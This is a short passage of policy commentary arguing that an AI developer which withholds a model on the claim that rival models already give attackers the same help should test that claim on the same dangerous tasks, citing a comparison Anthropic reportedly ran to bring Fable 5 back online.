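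Holding a model back prevents less harm if attackers can already get the same help from another company's model, but it is just as inconvenient for users. Any developer can claim that a rival model offers the same help, so one that does should have to test the claim by giving that model the same dangerous tasks. Anthropic ran that kind of comparison after the Amazon report in June, when it was trying to get Fable 5 back online. A developer that ran one before widening access would know how much protection its delay was still providing.
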